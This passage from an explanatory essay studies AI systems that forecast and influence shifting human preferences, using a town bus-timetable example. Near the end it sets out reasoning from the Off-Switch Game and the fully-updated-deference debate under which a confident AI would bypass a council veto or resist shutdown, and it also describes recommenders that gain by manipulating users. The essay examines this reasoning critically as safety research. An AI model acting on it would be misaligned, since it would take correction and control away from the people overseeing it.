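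Extrapolations are also harder to check than forecasts, because nobody can interview people who know everything relevant. Small extrapolations are the easiest to test. For example, the town could predict how opinion would change if residents knew the late bus's real cost, then tell 50 of them the cost and ask what they think. The further an extrapolation goes beyond facts that someone could explain to a resident, the less anyone can know about its accuracy.

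### People who are not there yet

Some of the people a ten-year plan affects haven't been born yet or haven't moved to the town. Carroll and colleagues suggest that their framework could treat a society like one changing person, with its combined preferences as the evaluator. The analogy is limited because the people who lose from a society's choice may not be the ones who gain. Derek himself gets whatever benefit comes from giving up happiness for poetry, but when a town gives up buses now for a better service later, some residents will go without buses and leave before the better service arrives.

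The usual starting point for combining different people's preferences is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss critically. The theorem assumes that every person and the AI follow the standard rules for choosing between uncertain outcomes, that they share the same beliefs, and that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. Under these assumptions, the AI's score for an outcome must be a weighted sum of everyone's scores. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, on the grounds that a fair judge would choose as if they were equally likely to be any of the people concerned.

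The theorem doesn't say who should be on the list. Suppose the town can build a new depot that would mean fewer buses for several years and a better service afterwards. Its 10,000 residents would lose 1 each, and 6,000 people who will be born there or arrive later would gain 2 each. With equal weights, the total is

−10,000 + 6,000 × 2 = +2,000

so the town should build. If future people count half as much, the total is −4,000 and it shouldn't. The decision changes at a weight of about 0.83.

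People offer two reasons for giving future residents less weight. One is that those residents may never come. If there is only a 70% chance that they will, their expected gain falls from 12,000 to 8,400, and the depot is no longer worth building even with equal weights. Because the expected gain already reflects this doubt, a town that also reduced the weight would count it twice. The other reason is that future people matter less. This is a moral claim and needs a moral argument, which is hard to give when future residents will wait at the same stop in the same conditions as current ones.

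Nobody can survey people who don't exist yet, so the estimate that they will gain 2 each is a guess based on people alive now. Their preferences may also depend on the decision, since a good bus service attracts people who like buses, and they will then approve of the depot. Future residents can't veto the depot or complain before it is too late. A town might therefore rely less on detailed forecasts of what they will like and more on keeping their options open, for instance by building a depot that could house other vehicles.

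The rule that every evaluator must prefer the plan to inaction is also hard to apply here. If someone would be born only because the town built the depot, it isn't clear how that person would score a history in which they never existed.

### Whether predictions may override present choices

A common objection to serving predicted preferences is that the AI could overrule what people want now in favor of what it expects them to want later. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the conflict between preferences at different times with Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Refusing would put her earlier preference above her present choice, but complying would leave little point in her original request.

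A forecast that Alice will regret the meal is useful to her, and the assistant should probably mention it. But its usefulness doesn't give the assistant a right to refuse, even if the forecast is certain to be correct. Her earlier request is a better reason to refuse, because she asked for the restriction herself. A table of scores may not distinguish between the two reasons. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't directly express people's preferences about how their preferences should change.

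The objection is weaker when people can easily revisit a decision. If most residents want the late bus this year and will want the midday service in year ten, the town can run each when residents want it. The forecast helps the town prepare for the change but gives it no reason to switch early. Present and future preferences do conflict over decisions that bind later residents, such as the depot. Ignoring the forecast in those cases also overrides somebody, because residents in year ten will have to live with what residents wanted in year one.

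A system can also overrule residents' preferences within a single year. If it has stopped asking, it has to predict even their present preferences, and residents may then contradict the prediction. Suppose it predicts that 60% want the midday service, but 55% vote for the late bus. The prediction may be the better estimate of what residents would say after a week's thought, but voting is a power they hold, like the council's veto, and a prediction can't replace it. If the council thinks people voted carelessly, it can hold the vote again.

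### Preferences as evidence instead of the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who include Carroll, think the search for the right preferences to satisfy is a mistake. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, often while choosing, and that the result depends on the context and on what people around them think. Decision theory explains how to satisfy a set of preferences consistently, but not whether the preferences are acceptable or which should take priority when they change. Dividing a person into selves and weighting each one also ignores the unity that makes those selves one person. They conclude that an AI should use preferences as evidence of what matters to people, without making their satisfaction its goal.

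They add that developers already do something like this. When raters compare two chatbot answers, developers usually ask them which is more helpful, truthful or harmless. The raters judge how well each answer meets a standard, and may not want either answer for themselves.

They propose aligning each AI system with norms suited to its role instead. A general assistant would act like a good human assistant, who doesn't claim to be certain what someone wants and doesn't choose for them when the options are hard to compare. It would help people make informed choices, let their values develop without manipulating them, and refuse to harm others. It might help Derek try writing for a month, without pushing him into poetry or talking him out of it.

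The people affected would negotiate these norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this is easier than agreeing on how to weigh everyone's preferences, and that it lets a society protect people whom a majority would ignore. They suggest, for example, that copyright holders might have a veto over an AI that copies their work, even if most users would enjoy the copies. For the town, a comparable norm might be that everyone can reach the clinic by bus on weekdays, however popular the late bus becomes.

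Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that an assistant must still learn what each user prefers, and that a reward function can suit narrow tasks, such as travel planning, where people readily trade one value against another. The best reply draws on these concessions. A norm about the clinic leaves most of the timetable undecided, and the town still needs to know how many people want a bus at eleven.

Following norms doesn't remove the problem of time either. Because actual negotiation is slow, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow an AI to follow norms that people would hypothetically agree to. Somebody then has to predict what people would agree to, which may differ between year one and year ten. Carroll and colleagues note that a reward function can represent norms as well as preferences, though perhaps not in the best way. If norms are represented this way, the eight objectives apply again, with the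 town's changing norms in place of Bob's changing opinions. The instruction to let values develop in acceptable ways also depends on which changes are acceptable, the question that Bob and Diana raised.

Norms can also override present choices. According to *Positive Alignment* (2026), standards suited to an AI's role may sometimes take priority over people's preferences. A resident who loses the late bus because of a rule about the clinic is overruled just as much as one who loses it because of a forecast. But residents can read the rule, argue about it and vote to change it, which is much harder to do with a model's weights.

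## Separating change the AI foresees from change it causes

A model that forecasts how each timetable will change residents' preferences also shows which timetable would produce a particular change. So any system the town uses to foresee these changes will also have the information it would need to cause them.

Suppose support for night buses falls from 60% to 40% over ten years, but would have fallen only to 52% on the inaction baseline. The AI's influence then accounts for 12 of the 20 points. Residents see only the total fall, and a forecast of 40% would be equally accurate whether the AI foresaw the whole change or caused most of it.

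Carroll and colleagues also define an incentive for influence. An objective creates one if all the policies that do best by it, not just some, change how preferences develop. Like their definition of influence in the previous section, this one includes accidental influence. An objective that rewarded only random behaviour would create an incentive for influence if that behaviour happened to change people's preferences.

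Other researchers use a narrower definition, under which an incentive exists only if the system could score higher by setting people's preferences directly. A developer can remove such an incentive by training the system so that it can't take its effect on preferences into account. This approach assumes that accidental effects are milder than ones the system is rewarded for, which Carroll and colleagues doubt is true in many real settings. The broader definition suits the town better, because a resident who loses the late bus and buys a car has changed whether or not the system's objective favoured the change.

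### Why a long horizon rewards changing people

The real-time objective has people score each step as they are at the time. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about this objective for a simple case, where the AI can move the person permanently from their starting condition into one other, and each action's outcome is certain. If the changed person's scores can average more per step in the long run than any the AI could get from the unchanged person, and the AI plans far enough ahead, then every best policy changes the person. As in Bob's case, the loss from making the change happens once, while the gain recurs at every later step.

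In the town, a resident who goes out in the evenings might score the present timetable at 5 a year. If the system cut the late bus, the resident would score that year at −10, then buy a car, stop caring about night buses, and score the cheaper timetable at 7 a year. Over H years the two totals are

leave the resident alone: 5 × H

cut the late bus: −10 + 7 × (H − 1)

Over eight years, leaving the resident alone scores 40 and the cut scores 39. The cut scores higher over nine years, by 46 to 45, and over the town's ten years, by 53 to 50. If the car owner scored the new timetable at 5.1 instead of 7, it would take more than 150 years for the cut to have the higher total. A limited horizon therefore does protect people from changes that would make them only slightly easier to please.

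The theorem doesn't show that the change is bad. Somebody who learns to enjoy cycling also becomes easier to please, and most people would welcome that. The theorem also doesn't show that a trained system will find the best policy. The result depends on the assumption that people can't change back, since an AI that had to keep accepting losses to change them might never make up for those losses.

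### Why a short horizon is no cure

Clickbait shows the limits of shortening a recommender's planning horizon. Suppose a reader clicks 5 times per visit when a site recommends news and 8 times when it recommends clickbait. After seeing clickbait, the reader becomes disillusioned and clicks only twice per visit, whatever the site recommends. A recommender that considers only the current visit chooses clickbait. Over three visits, starting with clickbait gets 8 + 2 + 2 = 12 clicks, while recommending news every time gets 15.

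The best plan for three visits, however, is to show news twice and then clickbait, for 18 clicks. The reader's disillusionment then comes after the last visit, so it doesn't reduce the total. In the version of this example that Carroll and colleagues analyse, the best policy also saves clickbait for the last step. A timetable system with a ten-year horizon would have the same flaw in year ten, when it could please residents with a service that the town couldn't keep running.

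YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and according to Carroll and colleagues the test succeeded. But they warn that a longer horizon can make other strategies worthwhile, such as encouraging addictive use, which takes many steps to work.

They also construct a case in which influencing a person is the best policy only at intermediate planning horizons. Doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing the person gives −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influence is therefore the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. If each step were a year, a system planning for ten years would influence people, while one planning for five or twenty would not. A developer who changes the horizon to prevent one kind of influence therefore has to check whether the new horizon encourages another.

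### Forecasts that make themselves true

A system that isn't rewarded for changing people can still change them if somebody acts on its forecasts. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely.

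Suppose four night buses in the town would attract 100 passengers and one would attract 30. The town runs four if the system predicts at least 60 passengers, and otherwise runs one. If the system predicts 30, the town runs one bus, 30 people ride it, and the ticket count matches the forecast. A prediction of 100 would also have come true, because the town would have run four buses.

At first the 70 missing passengers still want to travel and would say so in a survey. After a few years, many have bought cars or changed jobs and would say they have no use for a night bus. By then the forecast is right about their preferences as well as their journeys, because the timetable based on it changed what they want.

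Retraining on new data sometimes corrects such errors. Suppose the town can adjust the service smoothly, so that demand is 40 passengers plus 0.6 for every passenger predicted. A forecast of 50 then produces 70 passengers. If each new forecast equals the last ridership, the next forecasts are 70, 82 and about 89, and they eventually settle at 100. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable when retraining it on the data it produces yields the same model. They prove that retraining reaches a stable model if the measure of error is well behaved and a small change in the model has a small enough effect on people. The town's choice between one bus and four breaks the second condition, because one extra predicted passenger can triple the ridership. With that choice, retraining would never move the forecast from 30 to 100.

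A stable forecast doesn't always have the smallest error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to night workers. Suppose 70% of them would ride the bus on a given evening if the system predicted 50%, and each extra point in the prediction adds 0.2 points to actual travel. A prediction of 75% comes exactly true and has an average squared error of 0.188. A prediction of 83.3% leads 76.7% to travel, so it is almost seven points too high, but its average squared error is only 0.183 because it makes people's behaviour less variable and so easier to predict. A developer who selects forecasting systems by their accuracy after deployment could therefore favour those that make residents more predictable.

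Announcing a forecast can make it wrong. If the system says the 8.05 will be full, passengers may avoid it. The 2023 survey *Performative Prediction* recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought such reactions made economic forecasting impossible. Others replied that if outcomes respond continuously to predictions, some prediction will equal the outcome it causes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows how to find such forecasts efficiently, even when people respond abruptly, by letting the forecaster choose partly at random. These forecasts can be calibrated, meaning for example that 30% of the journeys given a 30% chance take place.

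But Perdomo also proves that a perfectly calibrated forecast can explain none of the variation in what people do. Suppose the system predicts that every resident will travel on 50% of nights, and the town responds by running the bus on a randomly chosen half of nights. Residents then travel on those nights. The forecast is correct on average for every resident, but it predicts whether they will travel on a given night no better than a coin toss. If the system had instead predicted travel every night, the town might have run a nightly bus that everyone used, and every prediction would have been right. A good record can therefore hide the system's influence, because the data would look the same if the system had predicted people's behavior without affecting it.

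More recent theory guarantees a kind of stability without assuming that people respond smoothly. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a proof that many ordinary methods of continual learning reach a stable random mixture of models, however people respond. Those methods need many deployments, and the paper aims to reduce that number. A town that deploys one timetable a year gets ten attempts in a decade, and even a stable result could be the one with a single night bus.

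### Estimating what would have happened without the AI

To measure its influence, the town needs to estimate the inaction baseline. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a predictive model as a causal intervention, like giving a drug. Measuring a drug's effect requires comparing people who took it with people who didn't, but ordinary records from a deployed system cover only people exposed to the model.

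Comparing successive versions of the system doesn't show how much deploying it changes people. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues' 2020 framework has no case in which nobody deploys a model, so it can define only the effect of replacing one model with another, not the effect of deployment. Retraining a stable model has an effect of about zero, even if deploying it changed people a great deal. A town that found no difference between this year's system and last year's might wrongly conclude that the system has no influence.

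If the town knows how many night buses each neighbourhood had before the AI, and later data show how ridership depends on the number of buses, it can estimate what ridership would have been under the old service. This works only if the AI affects ridership through the number of buses alone, and if that number varies enough in the later data. If the system always gives one bus to neighbourhoods where it predicts low demand, the town can't tell whether ridership there is low because of the neighbourhood or because of the service.

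Separating the two is even harder when AI use is widespread. People who avoid chatbots are a poor comparison group because they probably differ from users, and they still read text written by chatbots and talk to people who rely on them. Data from before chatbots avoid this problem but describe an earlier world. A randomized trial is more reliable. The town could keep the old night service in a randomly chosen half of its low-demand neighbourhoods for a few years and compare them with the rest. This would measure the effect of changing the bus service, but not the effect of anything the AI changes for the whole town.

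Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to estimate a recommender's influence on users' preferences before deployment. They trained a neural network on records of what a recommender had shown users and what they chose. Using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices, the network inferred how each user's preferences changed over time, and could then simulate them under a new recommender. As a baseline, they simulated a recommender that shows items at random. They would have preferred to use how preferences develop when people can see and consider everything available, but no such data can exist.

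Random recommendations are a questionable substitute for no recommender, and a random bus timetable would certainly not be neutral. The method also works best with records from many different recommenders, but the town's records would come from only one system.

The experiment's users were simulated, so the researchers knew their real preferences. They designed these users to drift towards preferences that suited the content they expected to see. They also made some preferences more rewarding for the recommender, because users who held them chose more predictably. They then compared recommenders that planned one step ahead with ones that planned many steps ahead, with and without a penalty for changing users' preferences. The penalised versions were also rewarded for choices that users would have liked under their initial preferences and under their baseline preferences.

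| Recommender | Score by users' current preferences | By their initial preferences | By their baseline preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Many steps ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Many steps ahead, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the highest engagement (first column) by pulling users towards one set of preferences. The penalty kept users' preferences closer to where they started but reduced engagement by about 30%, a drop the paper calls slight. The improvement in the last two columns is partly to be expected, because the researchers trained the penalised recommenders on those same scores.

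These figures assume exact knowledge of how users change. When the researchers used their learned model to evaluate the same long-horizon recommenders, the penalised one still scored higher than the unpenalised one. But the model greatly overestimated the unpenalised one's score by baseline preferences, giving +2.05 when the true value was −1.09. A town that relied on such a model might have approved a harmful system if it had no better one to compare it with. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would have an incentive to manipulate people, so the results show that the method can work, but not how often real recommenders manipulate people.

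### What happens with real users

Experiments on real people confirm that AI-driven platforms affect them, though many measure something other than preferences. *Constructive Alignment* cites a Facebook experiment with 689,003 people in which changes to users' feeds shifted the emotions they expressed in their own posts. It also cites a study from before the 2018 US election in which people randomly chosen to deactivate their Facebook accounts became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being, but consumed less news.

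The deactivation study includes a comparison group that didn't use Facebook, which most usage data lacks. But it measures the effect of one person leaving while others stay. If nobody used Facebook, the effects might be much larger or of a different kind. The study also can't separate the effects of the recommendation algorithm from those of everything else on the site.

Evidence is mixed on whether recommenders create echo chambers, in which people keep seeing views they already hold. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) cites experiments that found echo chambers, others that did not, and systematic reviews that reached no definite conclusion. It also cites experiments in which language-model writing assistants, search tools and chatbots changed people's opinions. Most of these studies measured only how AI influenced people. Qiu and colleagues asked what happens when models also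 learn from the people they have influenced. One challenge in the ProgressGym study had already simulated this loop for past centuries.

The hypothesis is that the loop leads a population to settle on false beliefs that are hard to dislodge. The model has N − 1 people and one AI, all estimating an unknown quantity, such as how many residents would use a late bus. Each person keeps making observations that are right on average. The AI combines everyone's estimates and reports the result. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinions, so they count those opinions twice. The AI then learns from the updated estimates, and the double counting continues.

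Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's estimate, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means as much as their own. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never settles on the truth if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Above this threshold, the weight of recycled opinion grows exponentially, while new observations add only a constant amount at each step, so early errors never average out. With 1,000 residents, the model reaches the threshold if the AI weights each resident at 0.05 and each resident weights the AI at 0.02.

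Whether such weak trust is enough to cause lock-in in a large population depends on how the AI's trust in each resident changes with group size. If the AI gave each of 1,000 residents a weight of 1/1,000, the product would be λ₂, and lock-in would require residents to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people do discount individual opinions in larger groups. The model also concerns beliefs about a fact. A preference for the late bus has no true value to which a town could fail to converge, so the theorem does not directly show that preferences lock in.

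Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents that discussed four topics from an online debating forum. In each round, the agents consulted an authority that had read and summarised all their opinions. The agents and the authority all ran on GPT-4.1-Nano. After 200 rounds, the agents had converged near one end of the scale on all four topics. The simulation illustrates the mechanism, but the researchers set the agents' level of trust and gave them no new evidence. The agents may also have converged partly because they ran on the same model and so gave similar answers from the start.

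To study real usage, the researchers analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They extracted the concepts in people's messages and measured how closely related these were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If the hypothesis is right, the diversity of concepts should fall, and its trend should turn downwards when a new version arrives, because new versions are trained on more recent human data.

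Over the whole period, diversity on these subjects fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The evidence on version updates was more consistent. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three updates with data, and each change was statistically significant. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for who they were, updates were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but the association was significant on only two, which did not include the main measure (p = 0.07).

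Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and aren't certain why the drops occurred. People may bring a narrower range of questions to a new version because it is better at certain tasks. Their questions are also only a rough guide to what they want, since they could ask about fewer moral subjects without changing their opinions. The data are therefore consistent with a feedback loop, but they don't show that people's values became more alike or that any change would be hard to reverse. Qiu and colleagues suggest that chatbot companies run randomised trials, which could test this properly.

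### Avoiding influence or governing it

Developers can try to stop a system from influencing people's preferences by shortening its time horizon, penalising preference change, or training it so that it can't take its effect on preferences into account. These methods are attractive because nobody has to decide which changes in people are good. Carroll and colleagues think developers have reason to be more cautious about influence when they can't clearly define what it would mean for the system to do nothing.

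*Constructive Alignment* argues that an AI can't plausibly avoid influencing preferences, because any system that structures people's choices shapes what they come to want. It proposes governing that influence by limiting what a system may do while it tries to improve people's well-being. The system shouldn't increase factual errors in the beliefs behind people's preferences, or bring their immediate wants into conflict with their longer-term values. People should endorse the result afterwards. When the system is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

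The limit most relevant to forecasting is a budget for influence. At each step, the developer measures the distance between people's expected preferences under the AI and under a baseline, then adds up the distances. Suppose a resident's probability of choosing the late bus over three years would be 60%, 58% and 56% on the baseline, but 60%, 55% and 50% under the AI. The distances are 0, 3 and 6 points, so the system has used 9 points of its budget. A second limit applies to the distance in any one year. The paper describes it as a limit on speed, but the formula restricts only the distance from the baseline, so it would allow a sudden jump to just below the limit.

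A more serious problem is that averages can hide influence. Suppose a resident would have stayed at 50%, but the AI makes them equally likely to end up at 90% or at 10%. The expected preference is still 50%, so the measured influence is zero. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, this would count as influence because the definition compares the whole range of possible outcomes. A developer could fix the budget by making it compare that range too.

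Requiring people to endorse the result afterwards has the same weakness as the final objective, because a system can change people until they approve. The budget restricts how far the system can change them, which is a good reason to impose the limits together. *Constructive Alignment* leaves open the size of the budget, the measure of distance and the choice of baseline. It suggests that the baseline for an AI tutor might be a human tutor instead of no teaching at all, but says that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable where people's existing course involves addiction or discrimination.

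For the bus timetable, governing influence is a more realistic aim than avoiding it, because almost any change in the service influences residents. The town can still avoid some influence by not rewarding the system for how satisfied residents become in later years, which removes the incentive to make them easier to please. It can also require a forecast for each possible timetable, including the existing one, so that the council sees how much each would change residents before it chooses. In the example at the start of this section, the council would see that support for night buses is forecast to be 52% under the existing timetable and 40% under the new one, and could ask why the new one lowers support by a further 12 points. However, if the system's estimate of the baseline were wrong by 12 points, the two forecasts might look the same, and a budget for influence would show none used.

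## Deciding how often people must still be asked

A wrong baseline stays hidden until somebody compares the system's forecasts with what residents say or do. The town wants to do this as rarely as is safe, because surveys cost money and people tire of answering them. The safe interval depends on how quickly the system's mistakes build up between checks and how much harm each mistake does.

### Errors that build up without feedback

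*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) proves how quickly errors build up when an AI assistant acts for somebody over T rounds. In each round one action is right, and the person's preferences switch at most K times. If the assistant never uses feedback after acting, its expected number of errors grows in proportion to T. If it corrects itself after its first error following each switch, it makes at most K errors, however long it runs.

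The proof needs only one switch. Suppose the town begins by preferring the late bus and changes to preferring the midday service in one of the ten years, each equally likely. Nothing the system observes depends on when this happens, so its ten choices can't depend on it either. By year t the switch has happened with probability t/10. Running the late bus that year is therefore wrong with probability t/10, and running the midday service is wrong with probability 1 − t/10. The best the system can do is pick the smaller risk each year, which means running the late bus for the first half of the decade and the midday service for the second. Its expected number of wrong timetables is

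(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0) / 10 = 2.5

For other values of T, the answer is roughly T/4. A system that is told about its first wrong timetable and corrects it makes one error.

The plan that makes 2.5 errors already uses a forecast, since it depends on the direction of the change and the odds of each date. Keeping the late bus for all ten years would produce 5.5 errors on average. If a sharper forecast correctly narrowed the switch to year five, six or seven, changing the timetable in year six would produce two-thirds of an error on average, which is less than waiting for a complaint would produce. Forecasting can therefore still help under the theorem, which shows that errors grow with T when uncertainty about the date also grows with T, as it probably does for preferences many years away.

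The proof also allows more asking beforehand than Liang and colleagues suggest. They assume that no round is ambiguous, so the assistant sees no reason to ask before it acts. But in the middle years of their example, even the best choice is wrong nearly half the time, which would normally count as ambiguous under their definition. The assumption describes an assistant that doesn't know preferences can change. One that did know could ask on a schedule. The town would make half an error on average if it surveyed residents before setting the timetable in every odd-numbered year, and two errors with a single extra survey before year six.

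The theorem's key assumption, that nothing the system observes signals the switch, is often false for buses. If the hospital moves, the system can read about it before setting the next timetable. If people stop riding the late bus, the ticket machines record it. Suppose such signals reveal a switch with probability q at the end of each year in which the timetable is wrong. The system then runs the wrong timetable for about 1/q years, or two years if q is one half. But ticket counts can't show that residents have started to want a bus that doesn't run, so the theorem applies in full to that kind of switch.

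Liang and colleagues also assume that each correction is truthful and identifies the right action. They acknowledge that real corrections are noisier. A town that rewrote its timetable after every contrary answer would mostly be reacting to people's mistakes.

They tested the idea with an assistant built on GPT-4o, in household tasks for 40 simulated users and online shopping for 20. One version had no memory of its users. The others stored what they learned from asking before acting, from corrections afterwards, or from both. After a first test, the researchers changed every user's preferences, let the versions learn again, and retested them. No version got feedback during the tests. The table gives the percentage of tasks each version completed correctly.

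| Version | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Asks before acting | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Learns from corrections | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household tasks, the version that only asked beforehand ended up performing worse than the one with no memory. Once it had stored an answer, it detected no ambiguity, so it rarely asked again and kept giving people what they used to like. In shopping, the same version did improve after preferences changed, so asking beforehand can sometimes help with such changes. Corrections produced most of the improvement in both settings, and in the household tasks, also asking questions made no clear difference after the change.

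These users were language models or fixed rules, and they always objected when the assistant got something wrong, which real residents often don't do. The household experiment also reversed its users' preferences, a much harsher test than the slow drift that panel surveys find.

### What a question is worth

Some timetable errors do more harm than others, so counting errors is only a start. Suppose the system could choose a new route for the 8.05 past the clinic. There is a 60% chance that residents want the change. It is worth +10 to them if they do and −10 if they don't. Keeping the current route is worth 0.

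| What the system does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Makes the change without asking or predicting | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.0 |
| Asks residents and does what they want | 0.6 × 10 = 6.0, less the cost of asking |
| Follows a prediction that is right 90% of the time | 0.54 × 10 − 0.04 × 10 = 5.0 |
| Follows a prediction that is right 75% of the time | 0.45 × 10 − 0.10 × 10 = 3.5 |

In this example, the value of asking is 10 × (1 − accuracy), which is 1.0 with a 90% accurate predictor and 2.5 if drift lowers the accuracy to 75%. If a survey costs 1.5, the system should ask only when accuracy is below 85%.

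The calculation needs the system's accuracy today, but the system last measured it in year one. If it still uses 90%, it will value a survey at 1.0 and not run one, when the survey is worth 2.5. *Moral Change or Noise?* found that a model's error can grow within days of its last training data. Some surveys therefore have to follow a schedule that doesn't depend on the system's estimate of its own accuracy.

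*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this way of weighing questions to work on the value of information by Dennis Lindley in 1956 and Ronald Howard in 1966. Language models can now do the calculation for requests in ordinary language. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that lists guesses about what the user wants, simulates the answers to a possible question, and estimates how much better it could act after hearing them. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In simulated cooking tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' hidden preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask, and it needed about a fifth as many questions. It also scored about six points higher than a version that always asked.

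The assistant also asked less when users could easily correct it afterwards. The bus example shows why. Suppose the town can undo the new route within a month, so that a mistake loses 1 instead of 10. Trying the change without asking is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6, and asking first adds only 0.4. The trial also reveals what people prefer, as asking would. The town can't undo the depot from an earlier section, so a mistake there still loses the full 10 and asking remains as valuable as before.

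A question isn't worth asking if the answer wouldn't change the decision, however unsure the system is of that answer. A system planning a bus timetable may be unable to predict what colour residents want the buses to be, but the colour doesn't affect the timetable. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), the best question is the one whose answer most reduces the uncertainty that matters to the decision.

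Other questions are avoidable because the person has already answered them or the system could look the answer up. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) gave eight language models a limit of one to three questions per customer-service task. Without a limit, the models had asked an average of 2.84. The limit reduced the burden on users by 36% to 73%, on a measure that also penalized questions that were hard to read or not worth asking, and the models kept 86% to 94% of their task score. When a model checked each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers, the burden fell by another 13%, with little further loss in task score.

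All of these reductions in questions come from tests on simulated users with a task to finish in the next few minutes. They suggest that systems can ask a good deal less without much harm when the user's preferences don't change. None of the tests measured what happens when the record of earlier answers is five years old. A check against a record that old would block the questions the town most needs to ask.

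### When the system is sure of itself

The same arithmetic determines whether an AI has any reason to let people overrule it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagine a robot that can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. The human knows what the action is worth, and the robot has only probabilities. If the human always decides correctly, the robot can't lose by waiting, because the human stops only the harmful actions. Its gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is the smaller of two amounts:

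- the chance that the action is good × its average benefit if good
- the chance that the action is bad × its average harm if bad

For the new bus route these are 6 and 4. Asking is worth 6 and acting unasked is worth 2, so waiting gains 4. As the robot becomes more certain, one of the two amounts shrinks. When it is completely certain, waiting gains nothing, so the robot has no reason to keep the switch working.

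Human error makes this worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. In the bus example, where a good change gains as much as a bad one loses, waiting is better only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the system. Suppose the council can veto a change but misjudges what residents want 15% of the time. A system with 90% accuracy that predicts "residents want this" has about a 7% chance of being wrong, so it would do better to bypass the council. If drift has lowered its accuracy to 75%, its chance of being wrong is about 18%, and it should defer. But a system that hasn't detected the drift will still use the 7% figure and overrule the council, even though the council is less likely to be wrong.

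Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers must represent uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident system is hard to correct and an underconfident one is not very useful. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers cases where the human and the AI each have information the other lacks. In these cases, an AI can have a reason to avoid shutdown even if the human is perfectly rational, and simple remedies, such as giving the human more information, can make the problem worse. A timetable system with years of ticket records will nearly always have information that the council lacks.

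A deeper objection is that uncertainty may only postpone the problem. The essay *updated deference* sets out an argument from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation. Suppose an AI lets people shut it down because they know more than it does about what it should aim for. It would do better to learn everything it can from watching people and then act on its own conclusions. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid being shut down now.

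The essay considers making the AI believe that it can't learn the right goal by observation. But if people's behaviour carries no information about the goal, the AI has no reason to think people would pursue it well, and so no reason to defer to them. An AI whose doubts no evidence could resolve would eventually average over the possible goals and treat the average as a fixed goal.

Stuart Russell, one of Hadfield-Menell's co-authors, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) that the AI in MIRI's example ends up certain of something terrible only because its designers started by giving the truth zero probability. He argued that an AI that began with a broad range of possibilities would act cautiously and ask permission while it learned, and that if it ended up very slightly wrong, people would still get nearly everything they wanted. Yudkowsky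 answered that an AI stops investigating when it expects that further evidence isn't worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He also expected any learning rule that people currently know how to write down to settle on something far from what they really value. In Astral Codex Ten's reading, they disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human wants that no evidence would correct.

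Such a model is easy to construct for a preference predictor. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a model can predict everything people do and still be wrong about what they want. A system with the wrong assumptions about human error would use those assumptions to interpret each new observation. Russell's broad starting point helps only if it includes the right assumptions.

Preference drift gives Russell's side some support that neither side mentioned. If preferences keep changing, the AI never finishes updating, so it always has a reason to consult people. But this doesn't give it a reason to obey them, since it could keep surveying people while resisting shutdown.

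A bus timetable system is unlikely to resist the council, but if it schedules its own checks, it will schedule fewer as its confidence rises, whether or not that confidence is justified. The council should therefore set the schedule itself and keep a veto that doesn't depend on anything the system calculates.

### An audit for the town

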